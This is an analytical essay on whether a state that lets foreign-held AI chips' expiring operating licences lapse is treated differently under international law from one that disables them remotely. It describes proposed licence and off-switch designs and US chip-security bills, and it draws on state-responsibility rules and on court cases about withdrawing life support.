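# Letting AI chip licences lapse versus remotely disabling chips under international law

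## The question, the legal terms and a running example

AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models, and data centres use them by the thousand. Engineers, policy researchers and some legislators have proposed chips that a government could stop after a company has sold them abroad. There are two basic ways to do this. An expiring licence is a signed digital message that lets one chip work for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation. If the chip does not get a new licence before the old one runs out, it halts, which is called a lapse. In remote disablement, someone sends a command that stops a chip that would otherwise have kept working.

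Letting a chip's licence lapse and disabling the chip remotely both leave the data centre's owner with idle machines, but international law may treat them very differently. A government that sends a disabling command has acted on equipment in another country, while one that lets the licences run out can argue that it did nothing and never owed anyone the next licence. If that argument holds, a state could shut down another state's data centres this way without having to justify itself under international law.

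Writers on these controls seldom distinguish between letting a licence lapse and disabling a chip remotely. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie (2024), an engineer who has published several designs for such controls, describes regulators withdrawing the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, classes the non-renewal of a licence as remote degradation and disablement. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) defines a kill switch as cutting off the access or updates that a system needs to keep running, which is closer to withholding something than to sending a command. Petrie and Ansari were writing about engineering and Chavez about American policy towards allies, so their vocabulary does not settle any legal question.

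Governments already cut foreigners off from technology by other means. Chavez recounts that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost a Microsoft-hosted email account after the United States imposed sanctions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone, and the department later reversed the order. In both cases an American company ran the service on its own systems. An expiring licence would give a government similar control over machines that the foreign customer owns and keeps in its own building.

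### Who proposes such chips, and for what

Most proposals start from export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have found ways round the restrictions. A chip that regularly needs a new licence is worth much less to a smuggler. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this case and proposes "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords and considers them for exports to countries where thieves or resellers might divert the chips.

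The second purpose is to enforce an agreement about AI itself. CNAS mentions this as a later use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes it the main purpose, and describes expiring licences as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale AI development after the hardware is already in place. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a more robust design, with the broader aim of defending chips against dangerous misuse. The purpose matters legally because a state that joins an AI agreement has presumably accepted the pause button in a treaty, while a state that buys chips may have accepted only the terms of sale.

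None of this hardware is ready for use against a determined government. Ansari says off-switches and remote disablement both still need research and development, and thinks the larger obstacle to remote disablement is political, since many states would refuse to give another state such leverage. Petrie's 2024 design, a change to the chip's built-in software, was meant to be quicker, and possible within about a year on chips that already had certain common security features.

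American legislators have considered mechanisms for disabling chips but have backed away from requiring them. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing them from booting up without a proper export licence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more cautious. It provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not ban such mechanisms, and it leaves the government's other export-control powers unchanged.

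The bill is now mainly about checking where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills in November for the annual defence act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

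### Five legal terms

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the basic rules on when a state is responsible for its conduct. The Commission is the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments routinely rely on them.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Suppose a crowd storms a foreign embassy while the host country's police stand and watch. The host state has committed a wrongful act by omission, because it had a duty to protect the embassy. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation, which can include compensation for lost profits. It cannot plead that its own law allowed what it did.

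Retorsion is an unfriendly measure that breaches no obligation. The standard example is recalling an ambassador. A state may do this simply because it is displeased, without a legal justification or an earlier wrong by the other side.

A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be unlawful but is excused, under conditions, because it responds to another state's prior wrong. For example, two countries have a treaty opening their airports to each other's airlines. One breaches the treaty by shutting out the other's airlines, and the other does the same in return. The second closure also departs from the treaty, so it needs the excuse. The Commission defines that excuse narrowly. The injured state may act only to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. It must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its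 rights without that notice. The measure must be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the wrongdoer complies.

Prohibited intervention means coercing another state in matters that international law leaves it free to decide. Breaking into another country's vote-counting computers to change who wins an election would be a fairly clear case. It is much less clear whether economic pressure qualifies. *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* discusses export controls that affect a vital resource as a possible form of economic coercion, and refers to the oil embargo of 1973–74, whose legality was disputed.

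Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, such as bombing a power station. Most states do not read the ban as covering economic pressure, so an embargo that shut the same power station by cutting off its fuel would ordinarily fall outside it. A state also may not use force as a countermeasure, whatever the other state did first.

A state that has stopped another state's chips needs a legal excuse only if it breached an obligation by doing so. Otherwise, the measure is at worst retorsion. Countermeasures are one such excuse, but they are available only against a state that has itself broken international law. Even without a treaty about chips, stopping them could breach an obligation, because the bans on intervention and force bind every state without any special agreement.

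### The argument under test

The case for treating a lapse as lawful without further defence has five premises.

1. Refusing to renew a licence is an omission.
2. An omission is wrongful only where there is a duty to act.
3. States have no general duty to supply one another.
4. So refusing renewal is lawful non-cooperation, like ending a supply contract or refusing an export licence.
5. Remote disablement lacks this defence.

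The chip needed renewing because somebody built it to stop by default, perhaps to meet a requirement of the exporting state. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether the later refusal to renew is a separate omission or the last step in something the state actively did.

The second premise follows almost directly from the Commission's definition, but it helps the refusing state less than it seems to, because under Article 2 an action, like an omission, is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. The refusing state's stronger argument is that general international law contains some broad prohibitions that bind everyone but very little that requires states to provide each other with goods. The question is therefore whether a treaty, a binding promise or some other legal source has created a duty to renew in the particular case.

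Premise 3 is probably the safest of the five. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Shivam Kumar attacks the way the United States rations chips but still accepts that states have a generally recognised right to control their exports, with only modest limits in international law. The premise has to be checked against those limits, which come largely from trade agreements.

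Premise 4 is more open to challenge. Refusing an export licence keeps goods at home, whereas refusing renewal stops goods from working after the buyer has paid for and installed them. The comparison with a supply contract works only if each new licence counts as a new supply, and a buyer who thought it had bought a working chip will dispute that. Even if the comparison holds, the refusing state might make renewal conditional on the other state changing its foreign policy. The rule against coercive intervention would then apply to that demand, even if the state was otherwise free to refuse renewal.

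Premise 5 could also fail if sending a disable command breached no obligation, because a lapse would then have no legal advantage over it. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to information and communications infrastructure violates sovereignty, regardless of its effects, according to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Other states have not gone that far. It is also debatable whether a command is "unauthorised" when the buyer knowingly accepted a chip designed to respond to it. Assessing premise 5 therefore requires working out what sovereignty forbids and whether a command that causes no physical damage could ever amount to force.

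### Supplier and Recipient

The running example involves two imaginary states, Supplier and Recipient, which are at peace with each other. Recipient has bought 10,000 AI chips outright, keeps them on its own territory and runs them on seven-day licences issued by Supplier. For comparison, Kumar reports that an American rule withdrawn in 2025 would have let a country in its middle tier import roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100-class chips over three years before further licence requirements applied.

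The example assumes that Supplier's export-control agency signs the licences itself, so its conduct is plainly the conduct of the state. If a private manufacturer held the signing key, Recipient would first have to show, for example, that the manufacturer was acting on Supplier's instructions. The example also assumes that Recipient has no spare licences. Unless otherwise stated in a variation, Supplier has no duty to renew, and Recipient has done Supplier no wrong that could justify a countermeasure.

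- Case A: Supplier issues no further licence. The chips work until their seven days are up and then halt.
- Case B: Supplier sends a disable command. The chips stop although their licences are still good.
- Case C: Supplier revokes a licence on day two, and the chip loses the rest of its week.
- Case D: The chips had no expiry timer when Recipient bought them. A later update added one without Recipient's knowledge, and Recipient's systems fetched licences automatically until Supplier stopped issuing them.

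The five premises fit case A best and rely on case B as a contrast. Case C, an early revocation, falls between them because Supplier can call it a licensing decision, as in case A, but is taking back something it had already granted. Ordinary American export licences are a rough parallel, since officials can revoke them "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out. A clause like that would protect Supplier in its own courts, but under the Commission's Article 3, international law would still determine whether Supplier had breached an obligation to Recipient.

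Case D is based on a real engineering proposal, but in this case the buyer doesn't know about the control. An update could add Petrie's 2024 design to chips customers already have. He expected owners to know about it, since governments might compel them to install it, or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases or of keeping a warranty. In cases A to C, Recipient knew about the controls when it bought the chips, so Supplier can at least argue that Recipient consented to them. Under the Commission's Article 20, a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of an act, but only within the limits of that consent. Supplier cannot make this argument about the timer in case D, even though the final step, issuing no new licence, is the same as in case A.

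## How expiring licences and remote disablement work

Case D is based on Petrie's 2024 design, the simplest detailed account of how an expiring licence would work. The design adds a few steps to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs before anything the owner loads.

### A licence that counts down

A licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The chip's firmware uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the recipient could read and copy its licences but could not write a new one.

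The chip handles a licence in five steps.

1. On starting up, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that the allowance makes sense and that the signature matches the public key.
3. It compares the serial number with its record of used licences. The number has to be higher than any on the record, so the same licence cannot work twice. The chip then adds the new number to the record, in memory that the owner cannot easily alter.
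4. It adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down with every clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting more and does no computing until one arrives.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 (a million billion) clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz completes 1.7 billion cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in about 6.8 days, roughly the length of Supplier's licences in the running example. The licence file contains no expiry date, so at 1.2 gigahertz the same licence would last more than nine and a half days.

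Because the licences carry no date, one that Recipient stored without using would still work a year later, and an owner with a stock of them could carry on for some time after the regulator stopped signing. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that the old licences are gone before issuing new ones. Switching the chip off, however, wipes whatever is left on the meter. Once a chip has loaded a licence, it does not need to contact anyone until the meter runs out, so owners could keep their machines off the internet and apply for licences by email.

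Petrie was filling in the details of two proposals from January 2024. In CNAS's version, a hardened security module blocks the chip from operating unless its licence and firmware are both up to date. A recipient would therefore have to keep installing new firmware from abroad, as well as renewing licences, to keep the chips running. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a similar licence in the same month. According to Ansari, chips under RAND's scheme would fall to 1% of their performance when the licence expired, rather than stop completely.

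*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, whose authors include Petrie and one of the RAND researchers, divides any such system into licences, meters and "throttling actions", meaning whatever the chip does when it has no valid licence. The meter could measure elapsed time, energy or arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles. A licence metered by elapsed time runs out whatever Recipient does, while one metered by arithmetic operations runs out only through Recipient's own computing.

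### Thousands of locks on one chip

Anyone who gets past a firmware lock can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when the block's allowance reaches zero. Without those operations, the chip's results would be faulty.

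To get its allowance, a block first generates a random number, 128 bits long so that a repeat is practically impossible. The chip sends this number, probably through its owner, to the authority that approves the chip's use. The authority signs a reply that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is genuine, increases its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one.

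The allowance starts at zero each time the chip is switched on. If a power cut hits Recipient's data centre on day three of a seven-day licence, the chips will not work again until Supplier answers a new set of challenges, because its earlier replies cannot be reused. Under this design, Supplier might have to act during a week it has already granted, and if it did not respond, the chips would be unusable for the remaining days.

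Ten thousand of the blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would need about 400 million, and the H100 has 80 billion.

Petrie compares each block to a deadman's switch, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it. The chip is designed to stop by default so that nobody has to find it or send it an "off" signal. A smuggled chip could be in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection, where a command from outside would not reliably reach it.

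Petrie chose expiry for this reason and not for a legal one, such as letting a government later describe the stop as an omission. The reason fits smuggled chips much better than Recipient's chips, which are in a known data centre and presumably online. An off signal would probably reach them, so Supplier could have used either mechanism.

### Commands and mixed forms

Under remote disablement, the chip runs by default and stops when it receives a command. It has to be connected and ready to receive that command. It would also have to check the command's signature, as it would check a licence, since otherwise anyone could shut it down. If the command sets a lock in the chip's memory, Supplier could lift the lock with a second signed command. If it burns out part of the circuitry, the damage is permanent. Ansari describes a permanent stop of this kind that is triggered by tampering instead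 of a command, in which the chip blows microscopic fuses when it detects physical interference.

Early revocation, as in case C, could work in two ways. If the chip has already loaded the full week's allowance, Supplier would need an extra function to cancel the rest, such as a command that sets the meter to zero, because no step in Petrie's designs lets a regulator cancel a loaded allowance. Using that function would be technically the same as remote disablement. If Supplier instead delivered the week as seven one-day licences, it could revoke the grant on day two by not sending the remaining five. Recipient loses the same five days either way, but only the first method involves a command to the chip.

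Some chips might also stop automatically outside permitted countries. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of a server in Australia checking chips in Indonesia. If the reply arrives quickly enough, the chips cannot be in China. Officials could then decide what to do about a chip that fails the test. Alternatively, the chip could do the timing itself and slow down whenever the result did not show that it was outside a restricted area, without an official making a decision at the time. A failed connection might then slow down a chip that had never moved.

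Any of these mechanisms could slow a chip instead of stopping it. At 1% of full speed, the figure RAND uses, Recipient's 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. A designer could also restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

### The facts a lawyer would ask about

The table compares these mechanisms, assuming that Supplier's agency controls the system and that Recipient knows about every function on its chips.

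| Mechanism | Who acts | When | Where | Does a signal from Supplier cross the border to cause the stop? | If everyone stays silent | Can the stop be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Supplier withholds a new licence and the chip halts itself | When the allowance runs out | Supplier decides at home; the chip halts in Recipient | No | The chip stops | Yes, with a new licence |
| Remote disablement | Supplier sends a command | Whenever Supplier chooses | Supplier sends the command from home; the chip stops in Recipient | Yes | The chip keeps working | Yes, unless the command damages the chip |
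| Early revocation | Supplier cancels a licence | Before the granted period ends | Supplier decides at home; the chip stops in Recipient | Yes, if the chip has already loaded the allowance | The chip works to the end of the period | Yes, with a new licence |
| Automatic halt by location | The chip, following a rule set in advance | When it leaves a permitted country or cannot prove where it is | On the chip, wherever it is | No, though the location checks themselves may cross borders | A chip that must keep proving its location stops | Yes, once it passes the check |
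| Reduced speed on expiry | Supplier withholds a new licence and the chip slows itself | When the allowance runs out | Supplier decides at home; the chip slows in Recipient | No | The chip slows down | Yes, with a new licence |

Lapse and remote disablement differ most clearly in two of these facts. In a lapse, Supplier sends no signal to stop the chip, and the chip stops if Supplier sends nothing, whereas under remote disablement it would keep running. Before a lapse, though, the two exchange many messages across the border. Recipient sends requests and Supplier returns signed files, perhaps every week for years, and the licence lapses when the next file does not arrive.

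The chips would halt if Supplier refused to renew their licences, but also if the network connection between the two countries failed for long enough. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, days for example, for people to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device. In the first hours of a lapse, Recipient might not know whether Supplier had refused or something had broken. A disable command leaves less doubt because the chip accepts it only with Supplier's signature, although a thief with Supplier's private key could sign one too.

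The entries on reversal hold only if Supplier still has its private key. If someone destroyed every copy, nobody could sign a new licence and the chips would be permanently useless, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

A regulator can also let licences lapse for some chips and not others. Each licence in Petrie's 2024 design names one chip, so a regulator that found fifty chips missing during an inspection could stop licensing those fifty and renew the rest. It could also withhold licences much more widely if a very dangerous AI capability appeared.

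### How much difference does the wait make?

Foreign buyers may not care which mechanism a supplier uses. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, in March 2024, Castro called the licensing proposals from RAND and CNAS kill switches, although neither depended on a disable command. Castro worried that users at home and abroad would fear the US government could shut down their computing clusters on its own. American officials had objected that China might remotely disable connected cars and port cranes in the United States, so Castro thought they could hardly expect even close allies to accept the same risk from American chips. Castro also argued that the controls would add costs for American chipmakers and make their products less competitive.

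CNAS responded to this kind of worry in a working paper later that year. Offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", it says, and the paper does not advocate one. Access would be predictable because an owner would know how much computing each licence covered, and a system could require several parties to agree before issuing a licence. On competitiveness, CNAS argues that licences could allow chip sales to countries that might otherwise face stricter export restrictions because of smuggling.

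CNAS is right that an expiring licence does not let a government stop a chip whenever it likes, but this is less reassuring the shorter the licence. If Recipient's chips had loaded their seven-day licences at evenly spaced times, half of them would still be working three and a half days after Supplier stopped signing new ones. Recipient could use that time to save its work, negotiate or look for other computers. With one-hour licences it would have almost no time, and Supplier could stop the chips nearly at will without sending a command.

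The proposals leave open how long a licence should last. Petrie wants regulators to limit the paperwork for owners while "retaining the ability to halt AI chip usage in an emergency", which is close to the power that Castro feared. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves the size of each allowance open, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which have drawbacks as well as benefits. Negotiating long licences would protect a buyer from a sudden stop better than relying on the absence of a disable command.

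### What exists in December 2026

Some chip companies have already restricted how customers can use their chips. Intel On Demand, for example, has required customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions, and CNAS lists a comparable IBM scheme. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Intel's and IBM's licences are for extra features or capacity, whereas Recipient would need a licence to use its chips at all.

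No working prototype of a hardware off-switch existed in April 2026, according to Ansari. Estimates of how long the work would take vary with how secure the result has to be. Petrie thought in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in firmware in about three months and a sturdier version in six. Petrie also thought the H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. CNAS estimated that properly hardened chips would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use.

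Security is the main technical weakness, because the owner has physical possession of the chip. Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, though attackers might struggle to repeat the work reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design is mainly meant to withstand a covert, well-funded non-state group. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. Recipient would be such a state once its licences lapsed, so Supplier should not assume that a lapse would keep the chips idle indefinitely.

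Congress is closer to acting on chip location than on expiring licences. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is a response to such smuggling. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would have required chips to support location verification before they could be exported. The March 2026 version is looser. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes periodic on-site audits as well as software and hardware. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

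According to Newsroom America, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks could make the chips less secure. An off-switch would raise a greater security concern, because an attacker who took control of it could disable chips that their owners were using lawfully.

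The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a Senate amendment would add it to the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the bill's final text in December.

The Act could help officials decide which chips to stop, but it would not require an off-switch, so they would need another way to stop them. Foster still wants a licensing requirement, and told MIT Technology Review in November that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced AI chips to have licences to operate. If owners had to renew those licences, the bill would require something close to case A.

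## Whether refusing renewal is an omission

In case A, an official doesn't sign the next batch of licences. The chips stop only because engineers had earlier made them require a weekly signature, so whether premise 1 is right depends on how much of this history counts as Supplier's conduct.

### Which part of a lapse is the conduct?

Case A has four steps.

1. Engineers build the expiry into the chip, perhaps because Supplier's export rules require it.
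2. The manufacturer exports the chip with Supplier's permission, and Recipient pays for it.
3. Supplier's agency declines to sign another licence.
4. The allowance runs out and the chip halts.

Building and exporting the chip are actions, but declining to sign a licence renewal looks like an omission. The harm is the chip stopping, and no person does anything on that day to cause it.

On a narrow view, only the refusal to sign counts as conduct. Supplier can support this view by arguing that building and exporting the chips harmed nobody. Recipient knew about the timer, bought the chips anyway and had full use of them for as long as it received licences. The narrow view also fits how people usually think about arrangements that end on a fixed date. Newspapers program their websites to lock out readers whose subscriptions have run out, but few people would say that a publisher had done something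 to a reader by not offering another year.

On a wide view, installing the timer and refusing to renew are a single course of action. Suppose a man fits a valve in his neighbour's cellar that will flood it unless he enters a code every Sunday. If he skips a week and the cellar floods, he can't plausibly say that he did nothing, because he fitted the valve. Criminal courts sometimes reach the same result by finding a duty to act. In R v Miller (1983), an English case, a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. Ignoring the fire was an omission, but he had a duty to do something about it because he had started it. Similarly, if installing the timer gave Supplier a duty to keep it from running out, refusing to renew could breach that duty even if the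 refusal was an omission.

Neither comparison fits Recipient exactly. Recipient agreed to the timer, much as the newspaper reader agreed to a year's access, but it owns the chips, while the reader never owned the website. The neighbour did own the cellar but had not agreed to anything.

Even refusing renewal may involve some action. If Supplier's server signs licences automatically, an official has to take Recipient's chips off the list before the licences can lapse. The International Law Commission has acknowledged that it can be difficult to isolate an omission from the circumstances around it. But it would be odd if Supplier's legal position depended on whether its officials had to act to stop the renewals or to send them.

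### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers treat this as part of a larger question, whether doing harm is morally different from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that if there is no difference, active euthanasia should be unobjectionable wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, and the failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and disease should cause an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. A consequentialist would see no moral difference between cases A and B if Recipient lost the same amount of computing in both, so the moral version of Supplier's argument can persuade only people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

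In *The problem of abortion and the doctrine of double effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) argued that the duty not to inflict harm is generally stronger than the duty to provide aid. Most people let strangers in distant countries starve, and Foot thought there was something wrong with them for it, but sending the strangers poisoned food would be much worse. She also distinguished two senses of "allow". Someone can allow a thing to happen by failing to stop events already under way, or by removing an obstacle, as when a person pulls out a plug and allows the water to drain away.

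Supplier would describe case A as a failure to stop events already under way, since the licence is running out and Supplier merely doesn't renew it. But Supplier may have started those events, whereas people who don't send food to a famine usually didn't cause it. If Supplier's export rules required the timer, the countdown exists because of Supplier, and each licence it signs determines how long the countdown lasts. In case B, no countdown was about to end. The command itself starts the events that stop the chip, so Supplier is doing harm.

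Foot's famine example also helps little with people who take back aid they gave. Jeff McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposed a test for such cases. Withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. In one of McMahan's examples, a Dutch boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, but eventually gets bored and hungry and goes home. The dike bursts and the town floods. The boy has let the townspeople die, because his help lasted only as long as he kept giving it. In another example, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison, then returns a year later and removes the seal. The worker kills the people who drink the water, because the seal needed nothing more from him. It also matters who provided the aid. If a stranger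 had dragged the boy away from the dike, the stranger would have killed the townspeople.

In case A, Supplier is like the boy, because each licence keeps a chip running for about a week, after which the chip needs another licence from Supplier. In case B, Supplier is like the worker who removes the seal, because the licence would have lasted its full term without further help from Supplier.

In Case C, the test's result depends heavily on the engineering. Cancelling an allowance that the chip has already loaded is like removing the seal. If Supplier instead withholds the remaining one-day licences, it merely lets the chips stop, because it still had contributions to make. Under Petrie's 2025 design, a chip needs a fresh reply after every restart, so, oddly, a power cut in Recipient's building would turn what had been self-sustaining aid into aid that needed another contribution.

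McMahan's test can classify what Supplier did in each version of case C, but it doesn't address Recipient's most likely complaint, that Supplier had promised a week. That complaint is about a duty, and McMahan accepts that many things besides the difference between killing and letting die affect how wrong lethal conduct is. Tracy Isaacs and other philosophers have criticised the account itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Isaacs's objections.

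### Is a licence aid at all?

Foot and McMahan were writing about people who need help, and it isn't obvious that Recipient needs any. It has paid for the chips, keeps them in its own building and supplies the electricity. A licence only lets the chips use computing power they already have. A coal merchant who stops delivering is withholding something the customer needs and doesn't have. It is harder to say that of a merchant who sold the customer a furnace, kept the key to its door and then declined to unlock it.

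Supplier's answer is that Recipient bought a chip that works for only a week at a time. Without the timer, Supplier might have refused to let Recipient buy any chips. Compared with having no chips, every week of use is a benefit that Supplier has chosen to give.

The strength of this answer depends on what the two sides agreed. If the sale documents described the licences as a security check that Supplier would repeat on request, Recipient can argue that it paid for the chips' whole working life. If they let Supplier decide each week whether the chips could run, Recipient received what it paid for even if Supplier refuses to renew the licences.

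The answer fails in case D because the licences there were not aid. Recipient's chips worked without licences until the update added a timer. The update took away something Recipient already had, and each licence gave it back for only a week, as if a thief had lent a stolen car back to its owner.

### Switching off a ventilator

Judges have had to decide what counts as an omission in cases about life support. Anthony Bland suffered severe brain damage in a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989. He never regained consciousness, and nurses fed him through a tube. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the hospital asked for a ruling that its doctors could lawfully stop the feeding. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that this would be murder. All five judges in the House of Lords agreed with the hospital.

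Lord Goff accepted that a doctor who ends life support may have to do something physical, such as flipping a switch, but still classed this as an omission. For this purpose, he saw no difference between stopping treatment and never starting it, because either way the doctor lets the patient die of an existing condition. An interloper who maliciously switches off the same machine may make the same movement, but Goff held that this could not be an omission because the interloper is interfering with treatment that someone else is giving.

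A third country that jammed the connection between Supplier and Recipient until the licences ran out would closely resemble Goff's interloper. The chips would stop because no renewal message arrived, as in case A. But the third country couldn't say that it merely failed to renew the licences, because it was never the one renewing them.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, one of the other judges, discussed an imaginary ventilator with a clock that someone has to reset every 12 hours, much as an expiring licence has to be renewed. He said that failing to reset the clock could not be a positive act, yet it would have exactly the same result as switching off an ordinary ventilator. Treating switching off as an act and failing to reset as an omission would therefore introduce "intolerably fine distinctions", so he concluded that both had to be omissions.

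That supports premise 1 more directly than anything else in the judgment, but it casts doubt on premise 5. Browne-Wilkinson used the clock example to show that the mechanism makes no difference. If switching off the ventilator and letting its clock run out are legally the same, Supplier's disable command and its refusal to renew might be the same too, and a lapse would have no advantage. Supplier could reply that a hospital that switches off a ventilator is ending treatment it is still providing, whereas a disable command cancels a licence that Recipient has already received. That is fair, but it relies on what Supplier had already handed over and could be argued whether or not the chips had a timer.

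Other differences also weaken the analogy with Bland. The doctors let their patient die of injuries they had not caused, whereas only the timer would stop Recipient's chips from working. The doctors also had no duty to continue treatment and, on Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning, no right to. Feeding an unconscious man through a tube was lawful only if it was in his best interests, and once the doctors reasonably decided that it was not, continuing would have been a battery. Supplier, by contrast, would break no rule by renewing, and it stops for its own reasons, against the wishes of the state that depends on it.

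The judges weren't comfortable with the distinction either. Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that the result would strike some people as "almost irrational", since doctors could let a patient die slowly for lack of food but could not give a quick lethal injection. Lord Mustill saw no ethical difference between the two and feared that the decision would emphasise the distortions of a legal structure already "morally and intellectually misshapen". They applied the distinction because it was the law of murder, but international law on AI chips has no comparable line of cases that obliges anyone to apply it.

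The California Court of Appeal had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier in *Barber v. Superior Court* (1983), a prosecution of two doctors for murder. Their patient, Clarence Herbert, had suffered severe brain damage after an operation and was in a coma. At his family's written request, the doctors removed his respirator and, two days later, after consulting the family again, the tubes that supplied food and water. The court acknowledged that such equipment is to some degree "self-propelled", but it treated each pulse of the respirator and each drop of fluid as "comparable to a manually administered injection or item of medication". Disconnecting the machine was therefore like not giving the next injection, and the doctors' liability depended on whether they had a duty to continue treatment. The court held that they had no such duty once qualified medical staff considered the treatment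 futile, and it stopped the prosecution.

Barber fits premise 1 well if each weekly licence counts as a dose. It is harder to apply within the week, because a hospital's respirator keeps delivering air, while Supplier delivers nothing after a chip loads its licence until the next one. The reasoning would fit much better with an AI service that a company runs on its own computers. The company's machines do new work for every answer they send a customer, so cutting the customer off means not doing the next piece of work.

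### Israel's ventilator timers

Israeli legislators wrote something very like Browne-Wilkinson's clock into law. Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who served on the public committee that drafted the law, explains in *Timers on ventilators* (2005) that Jewish religious law has traditionally permitted withholding treatment from a dying person but not withdrawing treatment that has begun. The committee worried that patients might refuse ventilators for fear of not being allowed to come off them later, and so die sooner than they needed to.

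The committee's solution was to fit ventilators with timers. Doctors would set the machine to run for a limited period, such as a week, after which it would switch itself off unless someone extended the time. Yechiel Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, traces the idea back to 1978, when the manager of a religious hospital proposed it to the hospital's rabbi, who approved. Orthodox Jews already used timers to control electrical appliances on the Sabbath, when they are forbidden to switch them on or off.

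The State of Israel's *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* (2005) bans withdrawing continuous treatment where that is liable to cause the patient's death, but lets doctors decline to renew cyclical treatment. Dialysis is naturally cyclical because each session ends before the next begins. The law's definition of cyclical treatment also covers treatment that is continuous "in its essence" but has been planned in advance, by technological means, to run in cycles. A ventilator with a timer therefore counts as cyclical, and a doctor who does not reset the timer is declining to start a new cycle.

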